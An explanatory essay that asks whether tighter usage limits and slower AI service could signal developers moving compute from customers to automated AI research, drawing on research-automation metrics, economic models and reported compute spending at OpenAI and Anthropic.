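# Shrinking AI service to customers as a sign of computing power moved to internal research

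## What the signal is and why anyone would look for it

The companies that develop large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use their chips both to serve customers and to do research on their next models. Chips are scarce, so using more of them for one job leaves fewer for the other. AI systems now carry out a growing part of the research themselves, and a developer that automated much more of it might come to value its chips more for research than for sales. It might then move some of them from serving customers to research. Customers would get tighter usage limits or slower answers, and an attentive outsider could take the worse service as a sign of this shift. The outsider could be wrong, since service also gets worse for many reasons unrelated to research.

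### Compute and who uses it

"Compute" means the computing power of AI chips. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or dollars. Training, the process that builds a model, can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and every token uses some compute.

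Customers mostly reach a model through a subscription, which charges a flat monthly fee for use of an app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model and charges per token. The flat fee causes trouble because, as the policy expert Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, a person who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which was never true of email. Developers therefore limit how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time, and they impose these rate limits mostly on subscribers.

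Heim thinks the contest for chips is better framed as research against serving than as training against inference, because researchers also need compute to test ideas. Research compute covers training, experiments, evaluation and data generation. It also includes a good deal of internal inference, in which a developer's own staff and its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) run models. Serving capacity is the amount of inference that a developer can deliver to outside customers in a given time. The research share is research compute as a fraction of the developer's total compute, and it can be large. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, based on the filing for its stock-market listing.

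### A feedback loop that needs no new chips

Slower chatbots matter outside the industry because they may be a sign of research automation, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define this as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the software-only version, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code from which developers build AI. The improved systems are better at research, so each improvement comes sooner than the last. This loop could be fast because it needs no extra chips. A better model can start working on research almost at once, while better hardware takes years because it depends on factories and construction. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs,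 the compute that a single leading developer already has could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Economists express this as r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1 after full automation, the workforce of AI researchers grows fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, from limited data. The best-known objection, set out by Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is that AI research takes both cognitive labour and research compute. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, a million new researchers will mostly wait for the same machines. This is a reason to doubt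 the explosion, but not the signal, because a developer whose automated researchers were idle for lack of chips would have a strong reason to find more, and the most readily available chips are those that serve customers.

### Why outsiders would have trouble seeing it

Companies use new systems internally first, so substantial automation could happen with no outward trace, as Chan and colleagues point out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that competition also gives companies strong incentives to use their most capable systems internally for work too strategically important or too risky to expose, such as speeding up AI research. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two participants said one milestone to watch for is a company deciding to keep its models to itself for a research advantage.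 Published test scores can't settle whether AI is speeding up a developer's research, because they only measure what a model can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes this and calls for direct evidence from within the companies.

Companies do publish some of that evidence. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation has reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects these figures and criticises companies for releasing them voluntarily, sporadically and each using its own measure. The criticism is fair, because nobody can tell which company has automated more by comparing a count of agents at Anthropic with a ratio of workdays at OpenAI.

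Even an invited inspector faces limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 and interviewed its staff. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself accounted for much of the difference. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute went to safety work was dropped from the assessment midway.

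Because of this gap, a sign that people can check without anyone's permission is appealing. Anyone with an account can record a usage limit or time a response.

### Four links from the laboratory to the customer

For worsening service to reveal automated research, four things have to happen in order:

1. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, makes research compute more valuable to the developer.
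2. The developer raises the research share.
3. Serving capacity falls short of what customers want to use.
4. Customers see a capacity symptom: a lower rate limit, a slower response, an outage, a waitlist, or some other change that may come from too little serving capacity.

A diversion occurs when a developer raises the research share and thereby leaves customers with less serving capacity than they would otherwise have had. The signal is meant to detect diversions caused by automation.

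Any step in this chain of reasoning could fail, including the claim that automation makes research compute more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research needs both researchers with ideas worth testing and the compute to test them, so a developer whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy or free up compute to match. That seems right, but automated researchers might also discover how to run the same experiments on fewer chips, which would weaken the incentive. Automated research may also still be too small a share of the work to make developers seek more compute. For one week in July 2026, Anthropic put AI-driven research at about 12% of its research compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

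Even if the pressure is real, the developer may not act on it, because customers bring in the money that pays for the chips. If it does act, customers may never feel it. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and gives 50 to customers, who use all of them. A year later it has 200 chips and has raised the research share from 50% to 65%, which leaves 70 for customers. They would have had 100 under the old split, so this is a large diversion of 30 chips. But customers still have 40% more capacity than before, so if their demand grew by 30%, nobody outside would notice the change.

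Now suppose the research share stays at 50%. The developer again doubles its chips and customers again get half, but this time their demand triples. They want the work of 150 chips and there are only 100, so the developer tightens limits and many customers complain. This is a demand surge, in which customer use grows faster than serving capacity while the research share stays the same. It produces the last two links of the chain without the first two.

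Customers may also not notice a shortage. Heim lists several ways to reduce customers' compute use without refusing them anything. ChatGPT's automatic mode selects which model answers a question, and a developer can make a smaller, cheaper model the default. A customer who gets a slightly worse answer may not connect it with a shortage of chips.

Events in the spring of 2026 show how people might be tempted to read a cut in service as this signal. In late March, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and users asked why a paid tool was suddenly giving them less. In the Scientific American interview, Heim attributed this to flat fees that do not cover heavy use and to the difficulty of forecasting how many chips to buy, since a company that buys too many spends huge sums on idle machines. He also said that companies constantly trade research off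 against service, but he did not suggest that automated research had tipped the balance, and users could not have told from their experience whether it had.

### The metric behind the idea

The first half of the chain has a basis in a published proposal for measuring research automation from company records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), which has the same first author as the paper on intelligence explosions, proposes 14 metrics. They range from test scores and staff surveys to a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, is how much compute a developer uses for each stage of training, for evaluation, for experiments, for internal inference (such as coding and research agents) and for external deployment, which here means serving customers.

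A shift towards internal inference would suggest that AI agents are taking over work that people used to do, because the computing power those agents use counts as internal inference. A rise in internal inference alone is weak evidence, because a growing company uses more of everything. Chan and colleagues therefore compare it with external inference, the computing power used to serve customers. If the company has simply doubled in size, both should roughly double and the ratio between them should stay about the same. If internal inference grows fivefold while external inference doubles, automation is a better explanation than company growth.

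Chan and colleagues rate the metric as fairly feasible, since developers already track their compute closely for budgeting and planning. The hard part is deciding which compute counts as experiments and which counts as agents at work. They suggest automatic classifiers that would tag each job on a cluster or each agent's log. Outsiders can make rough estimates from what a company spends, but those estimates miss details that matter here, such as the split between internal and external inference.

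The limitations they list are substantial:

- A breakthrough in efficiency lets a developer do the same work with less compute. Internal inference could then fall while automation stayed level or even rose.
- The division between internal and external inference may depend heavily on market conditions and on what investors want.
- Companies organise research differently and may label the same activity differently, so one company's figures may not be comparable with another's.

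Most of the 14 metrics have other weaknesses too. They register automation only after it has happened, and their relation to the pace of progress may be far from linear. A developer could automate nearly everything and still wait on one human task, such as choosing research directions. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. The companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and they class compute figures as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources to its competitors. Since then, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) has included compute allocation among three measures that the company published about itself, and Dean and Larsen's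 *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) has called for companies to log and disclose all their compute by type of workload.

Metric 12 relies on records that only the developer holds, and customer symptoms are a distant proxy for them. A subscriber who hits a limit learns at most that serving capacity is short relative to demand at that moment. Chan and colleagues recommend comparing internal inference with inference served to customers, but the limit gives no information about the first and little about the second, since customers cannot see how much the developer is serving in total. They also cannot see what kind of research is using the chips. Suppose a developer cuts its customers' allowance to make room for one very large training run that human researchers designed and supervise. The company's records would list that compute under training, which would distinguish it from a surge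 of automated researchers, but customers would see the same cut as if 30,000 agents were using the chips.

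## Why automated research might take computing power from customers, and what would hold it back

A developer that moves chips from customers to research gives up revenue now for a better model later. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much those particular chips would add to research and how much they were earning from customers. Even a developer that depends on its customers for survival could gain by moving one more chip to research, if that chip was serving people who pay very little.

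### The value of the last chip-hour

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chip-hours each day. It runs its most promising experiments and serves its best-paying requests first, so each further chip-hour adds less than the one before, in research as well as in sales. If the last chip-hour in research is worth more than the last one spent on customers, the developer gains by moving some compute to research. It keeps gaining until the two are worth the same:

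g × W = m + k

The left side is the value of one more chip-hour in research, and the right side is the value of one more chip-hour serving customers.

- g is the research progress that the chip-hour produces.
- W is what a unit of progress is worth to the developer, through later sales, lower costs or a lead over rivals.
- m is the revenue that the chip-hour brings in from customers, minus any costs other than the chip.
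- k is what it protects beyond today's revenue, such as the future spending of a customer who would otherwise leave.

The equation leaves out the cost of the chip because the developer pays it either way. No outsider can measure g or W, and developers probably have to guess at them too. But the equation does show that automation would mainly affect g and W, and it shows where the resistance would come from.

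An example with invented numbers shows how far the chips might move. Suppose a developer splits 100 chips evenly between research and customers, and the last chip on each side is worth $3 an hour. Assume that doubling the chips on one side halves the value of the last one there. If automation doubles the value of every research chip, the last one is worth $6 an hour, while the last customer chip is still worth $3. The developer then moves chips to research until the last chip on each side is worth $4.50 an hour. That leaves about 67 chips for research and 33 for customers, who lose a third of their capacity.

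The result changes if the developer can rent more chips. At $3 an hour it would rent another 50, use them all for research and leave customers with the 50 they had. At $4 it would rent only 12 or 13, and customers would be left with about 37. At $4.50 or more it would rent none. How much computing power customers lose therefore depends on the price of extra chips and how soon they can arrive.

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which cost far more than comparable compute on multi-year terms, according to its amended prospectus as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Largely as a result, its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A company would only pay such a premium if it thought the compute was worth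 even more to it, so the purchase is good evidence that Anthropic was short of compute. But it doesn't show whether research or customers had used up the compute Anthropic already had.

The example also assumes that the same chip can either serve customers or run research. This may be roughly true for Anthropic. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that the company spent years building to place its workloads on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud providers.

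### What would raise the value of research

Human researchers are scarce, and a company can't double their number in a month. Chan and colleagues point out in their proposal for measuring automation that copies of an AI researcher can run in parallel, day and night, for as long as there is compute to run them. An extra chip-hour used to be of little use without a person who had an idea worth testing and the time to test it. If AI systems can do that person's work, the developer can use some of its extra compute to run the AI researcher and some to run the experiment.

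The experiments that AI agents run may well take more compute than the agents themselves. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An agent needs only internal inference for the ideas, the design and the analysis. But it might write the code for a training experiment in ten minutes and then run it on hundreds of chips for days, so the number of agents at work is a poor guide to how much compute they will use. Anthropic has reported that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Much of this code may be unrelated to experiments, and more code isn't the same as more progress, but a company that writes research code faster will usually have more of it waiting to run.

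Automation could also raise W. An improvement to a model normally earns money when customers buy the next version. If the model also does the research, the improvement makes later research better too, and a developer that automates research a few months before its rivals could see its lead grow. Such a developer might accept a large loss of revenue this quarter. The size of the loss it would accept depends on r, the returns to research effort. If ideas become harder to find too quickly, the lead fades and W is not much higher than before.

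### Whether more researchers need more chips

The size of g after automation depends on whether research labour and compute are complements or substitutes, which is disputed. Two inputs are complements if adding one is of little use without adding the other, as with drivers and lorries, and substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly how readily a producer swaps one input for the other when their relative price changes. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and those with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes.

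Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who each keep 50 chips busy with experiments, and automation gives it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers. If labour and compute are strict complements, 9,000 of them have no chips for experiments, and research goes no faster. Every additional 50 chips would put one more researcher to work, so the developer could use 500,000 chips for experiments instead of 50,000. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the 10,000 researchers can get much more out of the same 50,000 chips by thinking longer about each experiment, running smaller ones and giving up on weak ideas sooner. More chips would still help, but the developer could make good progress without them.

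Evidence is mixed on whether research labour can substitute for compute. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. A developer that can predict this well can skip many failed experiments, and so substitute labour for compute. Whitfill and Wu tested the objection that compute would be a bottleneck by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in the basic version of their model, but complements in a version that allowed for experiments needing more compute as the leading models grow. The data cover only four companies, in a period when people did nearly all the research, so neither estimate is strong evidence about a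 workforce of 10,000 agents.

Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D*, lean towards the view that research labour and compute are complements, and expect a shortage of compute for experiments to slow progress. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need.

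If compute is the bottleneck, the pressure to take chips from customers should come early, because an extra chip becomes much more useful as soon as there are idle automated researchers to use it. The effect is limited, though, because once the developer has moved the chips it can spare, making the researchers cleverer adds little, and the value of an extra chip-hour falls again as the best experiments get done.

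If labour can replace compute, the pressure to take computing power from customers might start weak and grow. Automated researchers also run on chips, and each better model produces more research per chip-hour of internal inference. So g could rise with every generation, giving the developer a growing reason to run more researchers even if it ran no more experiments. This again requires that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

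### What would hold the developer back

Revenue pays for the chips, so a developer that takes too much computing power from its customers may later be unable to afford its research. Forlini compared Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion with its compute costs of $5.6 billion, a ratio of a little over two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute. Research compute brings in no revenue directly, and it made up most of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If it also made up most of the second-quarter bill, each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in more than four dollars.

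The last chip-hour earns less than this average, because a developer would drop its least profitable work first. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, according to *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026). Serving them less would lose the company money at once. A subscriber has already paid for the month, so m is zero or below for another hour of heavy use, and the only reason to serve it is k, the risk that the subscriber will cancel. Diverting computing power to research would therefore probably affect subscribers before API customers. But a developer facing a demand surge would have the same reason to limit subscribers first, so limits on subscribers would not show whether research or demand was the cause.

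Anthropic could survive a fall in revenue for some time. Kedrosky counts $112 billion in cash and equivalents and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, together more than seven quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate. But Rijo puts the company's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion. Only a large and growing business could pay for that, so diverting computing power from customers for years is much harder to imagine than doing so for months.

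Shareholders might object to even a brief diversion of computing power from customers, but Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little power to stop it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can generally elect the majority of the board. The company must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. A developer whose shareholders have the usual control might find it harder to defend a quarter of lost sales.

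Contracts can prevent a developer from moving chips to research, even when research would make better use of them. Some business customers pay for reserved capacity or a promised level of availability, and the developer has to keep enough chips to provide it. Large customers are well placed to ask for such terms. Rijo reports that Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have even more leverage, because they buy Anthropic's models, have invested in the company and supply much of its compute. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own compute needs first, according to Forlini, so cutting service to them could put Anthropic's own supply at risk.

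Customers without such a contract can go elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its compute even though its customers can leave at any time. Losing a customer could cost far more than this month's bill. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as the same customers had spent a year earlier. That makes k large, though it would shrink if rivals also lacked the chips to serve customers who left.

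Finally, efficiency gains can free capacity, and some of them come from research compute itself. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can, for example, train a smaller model for longer until it performs as well as a larger one, and the smaller model takes less compute to run. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times the training compute allows a tenth of the inference compute at the same quality, the developer can use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

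More generally, suppose that multiplying training compute T by 10^β lets the developer divide inference compute I by 10^α. Total compute is lowest when αI = βT, because a small step in either direction then saves nothing. Training should then take a fraction α/(α + β) of the total, or half if α and β are equal. The reasoning is the same as in the equation for research and customers, but here it only finds the split that delivers a given quality of answer with the least compute. It leaves out experiments and research agents, and assumes that the developer knows future demand. Epoch AI also expects the exchange to stop working once a developer has used up the known ways to trade training for inference.

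Even so, it shows that customers do not always lose in the long run when chips are taken from them. A training run that tightens usage limits this spring might allow more generous ones in the autumn. But the saved chips might not go back to customers, since the developer would again compare serving customers with doing research and might choose more research.

### What published scenarios assume

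The best-known scenario of automated research is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that by March 2027 runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any human. The company's progress in algorithms speeds up only about fourfold, because research needs more than coding. OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems to itself for a while and later sells a cheaper version to the public, so it does not give up its customers.

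The scenario's compute supplement estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superhuman AI researchers on roughly 6% of its compute. If that is right, a developer could run the researchers themselves without customers noticing much. The estimate does not include the experiments those researchers would run, which would have to account for any large diversion of compute.

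The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a quantitative forecast called the *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. In the model, coding labour and compute together produce experiments, and each can only partly replace the other, so the model treats them as complements. The forecasters set future compute for agents and experiments in advance, so the model does not predict whether a developer would take chips from its customers. A forecast of rapid progress from the model therefore does not imply worse service.

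### What developers say they plan

The leading companies say they intend to automate their research. Chan and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It said this trend points, "given enough compute", to a system that can design and build its own successor, a stage it called "closing the loop".

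The same phrase appears in accounts of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading that closing the loop is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. On that reading, W is very large because the company's survival would depend on research progress, but the reading is one commentator's blunt summary.

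Anthropic gave a more specific warning a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo quotes new wording that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment, the warning rests on internal estimates and on expectations for the next models, and Anthropic does not think any current model meets the definition. The company also admitted that it had failed to notice large increases in its research speed in the past. If Anthropic can miss such increases, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell from its service when one happened.

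IT之家 also reports that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in charge. This limit would do little to reduce the computing power used for research, because a few people could supervise agents that use a very large number of chips.

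Sceptics can reply, as the Chinese report notes, that a prospectus is partly an advertisement. It is also a legal document in which companies list every risk they can think of. Both are reasons not to treat "imminently" as a forecast with a date. They are weaker reasons to doubt the intention to automate research, which Anthropic had already described in June. But none of these statements describes a plan to take chips from customers to do it.

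### When automation would leave service alone

In several cases a developer could automate much of its research without giving customers any less. In the simplest case, it finds enough new chips at close to the old price, like the developer in the example that rents 50 more at $3 an hour. New data centres take years to build, so research that speeds up over a few months is more likely to reduce service to customers than research that speeds up gradually as the supply of chips grows.

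A developer may also have spare compute at night, when many of the chips it needs for its customers' busiest hours are used less. Research agents and small experiments can run on those chips overnight and stop in the morning, which raises research's share of compute without slowing answers to customers. Large training runs are less suitable because they need the same chips for weeks.

Automated research might also reduce the compute needed for each answer. If AI researchers halved it and customers asked for no more answers than before, the developer could move half the chips that serve customers to research with no loss to anyone. In practice, use tends to grow when answers take less compute, and enough new use would leave no chips to spare.

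Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic has said AI companies, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. A slowdown that limited research compute would leave more chips for customers just as automation became powerful. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, so a slowdown would depend on its rivals and on governments.

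The last case may be the most likely, because a model good enough to do AI research can also do much other expert work. Customers would pay more for it, so m would rise together with g. Erdil and Barnett mainly argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy. If they are right, the customers' side of the equation could rise at least as fast as the research side. In the example with 100 chips, if automation doubled the value of the last chip on both sides, the developer would have no reason to move any chips, and customers would keep their 50.

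## How developers divide computing power between research and customers

According to the figures available to outsiders, OpenAI and Anthropic put about half or more of their compute into research. A high research share is therefore normal for a leading developer and isn't by itself evidence that compute was diverted from customers. Most of the figures come from leaked accounts or investor documents, and they measure dollars rather than chips. They can show the rough size of the research share, but not small changes in it.

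### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, which makes the research share about 74%. The estimate starts from figures OpenAI gave investors in September 2024: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of the total. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure. The assumption makes little difference, since the research share would be 77% with a three-year schedule and 69% with no adjustment.

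The investor figures are less certain, because they are based partly on projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%, which is plausible.

OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to the reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split between research and inference as roughly even. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts OpenAI's 2025 inference costs at $8.4 billion, or 52% of the cloud bill, which is consistent with a roughly even split.

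Another set of leaked figures fits less well. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue (the direct cost of what it sold). Those payments alone would put the research share at 64%, but they exclude OpenAI's other suppliers, and the research payments may cover more than compute. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the Where's Your Ed At exclusive that published the figures, says only that the research payments were most likely for training. TechSpot gives OpenAI's whole cost of revenue as $7.5 billion, which is less than Sacra's figure for inference. Either one figure is wrong or OpenAI books some of its inference under another heading. A research share from half to nearly two-thirds seems possible.

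Even the top of that range is below the 74% of 2024, so OpenAI's research share fell in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled during the year, so research still got more compute. If the share fell from 74% to 50% while the total quadrupled, research compute nearly tripled and serving capacity grew more than sevenfold. This calculation is rough because it applies the split of a whole year's spending to the chips OpenAI had at the end of the year.

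### Anthropic from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 split from reports in the technology publication The Information. It treated the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as research compute. Anthropic's reported revenue was $4.5 billion, and its reported gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 40%. Epoch AI counted the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as inference spending. Research therefore made up 60% of the combined $6.8 billion.

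Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative". If Anthropic's direct costs include items such as payment fees and customer support, it spent less than $2.7 billion on inference and the research share was higher than estimated. The same analysis covers MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock market listings required them to publish detailed accounts. Both spent far more on research compute than on serving customers, as expected of companies with little revenue.

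| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute for customers | Research share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | roughly half | Epoch AI, Sacra |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.945 billion | less than $3.0 billion | more than half | Downing |
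| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI |

Anthropic's prospectus shows compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports that most of the compute went to research and development, and that an estimated less than a third served customers. A third of the total would be just under $3 billion, so each dollar spent on compute for customers brought in at least $5.40 in revenue.

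That is a very high return, but another report supports it. Palazzolo gives a margin of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and if it applies to the first half of the year, serving them cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. This agrees with Downing's "less than a third".

The customers' share of Anthropic's computing spending fell from about 40% in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, to less than a third over six months of 2026. If the two figures are comparable and research took the difference, Anthropic diverted part of its computing budget from customers to research. Under the old split, customers would have had about $3.6 billion of compute in those six months instead of less than $3 billion. But Anthropic still spent roughly twice as much on serving them as in an average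 half of 2025. The comparison is shaky because the 2025 figure is partly guesswork and some of the 2026 spending may have gone to neither research nor paid service.

Revenue grew much faster than spending on service. Anthropic earned about seven times as much in the first half of 2026 as in an average half of 2025. Cheaper inference, better-paying customers, and the usage limits Anthropic tightened in the spring could each explain part of the difference.

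Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra's profile of the company. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the expense at 58% of revenue, up from about 48% in the second quarter. Compute spending rose by more than three-quarters between the two quarters, while revenue rose by 47%.

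These numbers don't by themselves show a research boom. About half of the third-quarter expense was the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, for which Anthropic paid much more than its usual price. If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour and Anthropic had rented none the quarter before, its computing power grew by only about a third. The totals also don't show how Anthropic split the new chips between research and customers. The expense could later fall without any loss of chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity in its own dedicated data centres.

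### What shares of spending leave out

A dollar can buy very different amounts of compute. In 2025 Anthropic's cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's. Yet an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. Epoch AI offers several explanations for the gap:

- Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, so that it paid for only a few months of it.
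- It rents many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's.
- Its chips may do less work for each unit of electricity.
- The two companies may count their costs differently.

OpenAI was also estimating a rival's capacity, and Epoch AI treats the figure as less certain for that reason.

Chip prices could distort the split within one company too. If a developer spent equally on research and customers but paid twice as much per unit of computing power for its research chips, research would get a third of the company's computing power.

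Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that experiments waste a good deal of chip time through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, keeps its chips busier, so a dollar spent on it generally buys more operations than a dollar spent on experiments. But inference also uses chips less fully than training does, so it is unclear whether the research share would rise or fall if it were measured in operations instead of dollars.

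Internal inference is even harder to find in the accounts, because a company could book its engineers' coding agents as research, as general software costs or as part of running the product. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, since a use that took 1% of a research budget would take 64% after six months. The doubling time doesn't show whether the agents use much of OpenAI's compute yet.

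Research's share of computing power can also stay level while the AI-driven part of research grows. If research took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, the AI-driven 12% of that research was 8% of the company's total. The company could double the AI-driven part by running fewer human-designed experiments, without taking any compute from customers.

Finally, some customers use a developer's models through another company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own products, and this inference probably doesn't appear in OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI's high estimate is that it uses about 25% as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. Adding that much would lower OpenAI's 2025 research share from 50% to 40% without any change in its research. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, so its bill probably includes this use. A comparison of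 the two companies' research shares therefore partly reflects their contracts.

### How much of the compute can move

A developer can only divert chips that it controls and that suit the other job. Large training runs are the hardest to interrupt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. OpenAI's total computing power grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to nearly 400,000 during 2024, so the run could have used a large share of it for months. Using those chips to serve customers during a few hours of high demand would have meant stopping the run.

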